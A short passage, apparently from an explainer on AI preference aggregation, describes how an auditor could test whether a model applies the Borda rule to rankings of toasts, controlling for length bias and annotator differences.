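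If the model usually put the Borda winner first, that would be good evidence that it applies the Borda rule to this kind of request. The auditor would need several versions of each response, because a reward model might favor toast B just for being longer. The people who rank the test responses would also have to resemble the original annotators. Otherwise, a mismatch could mean that the two groups wanted different toasts, even if the developer had counted the votes as described.
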